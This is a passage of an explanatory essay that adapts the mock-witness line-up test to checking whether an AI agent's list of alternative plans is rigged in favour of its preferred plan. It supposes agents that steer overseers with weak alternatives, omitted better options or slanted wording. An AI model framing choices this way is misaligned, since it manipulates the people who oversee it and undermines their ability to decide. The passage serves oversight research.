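### Testing a line-up

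Police line-ups raise a similar problem. A witness looks at a suspect among several other people, known as foils or fillers, whom the police know to be innocent. If the witness remembers a man with a beard and only the suspect has a beard, picking him out proves very little.

In 1973, the psychologists Anthony Doob and Hershi Kirshenbaum introduced a way to check this. They gave the witness's description to people who had not seen the crime and asked them to pick the suspect from the line-up. With only the description to go on, about one in six of these mock witnesses should pick the suspect from a fair line-up of six people. If half of them do, the foils are too weak. Researchers later expressed this as the line-up's functional size, the number of mock witnesses divided by the number who pick the suspect. When half pick the suspect, the functional size is two, as if the line-up had only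 one credible foil.

A company could test an agent's lists similarly. Software would remove the recommendation and the explanation, give the plans neutral names and shuffle their order. People who had not seen the report would guess which plan the agent preferred. If the list contained P, R and doing nothing, nearly everyone would guess P, and the functional size would be close to one.

Unlike a suspect among foils, an excellent plan should stand out from the alternatives. If the agent had proposed S and listed P and R beside it, everyone would guess S too. A high rate of correct guesses therefore shows that the list contains no serious competitor to the agent's plan, but not whether the agent left one out. To find out, the company would have to look for stronger alternatives from another source. If it found none, the agent's plan would deserve to stand out.

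A second version of the test separates the quality of a plan from the way the agent presents it. Heres and colleagues replaced drug names with letters and doses with an "x". Software could similarly mask the days and the risks, leaving only the wording, the amount of detail and the layout. If the agent describes every plan the same way, readers should then do no better than chance at guessing its favourite. With five plans and 30 readers, about six would guess correctly by chance, and twelve or more would do so only about one time in a hundred. A result that high would mean that the agent had described its favourite differently, for instance with praise like that for PostgreSQL in Google's example.

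Neither version of the matching test can detect a missing plan. A list of only P and Q would probably split the readers and pass both versions, even though S is better than either plan. The test can check a list that came from a random draw, a rule or an independent source, but it can't replace those ways of making the list.

Paying thirty readers for every report would be too expensive, so a company would have to test a sample of reports. It could use AI models as readers, but a model closely related to the agent might guess correctly because it has similar preferences. Even without a panel, the overseer can compare the plans under masked names and choose one before learning which the agent prefers. One participant in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted the AI to mark its recommendation among the alternatives, and the software could add that mark after the overseer chooses.
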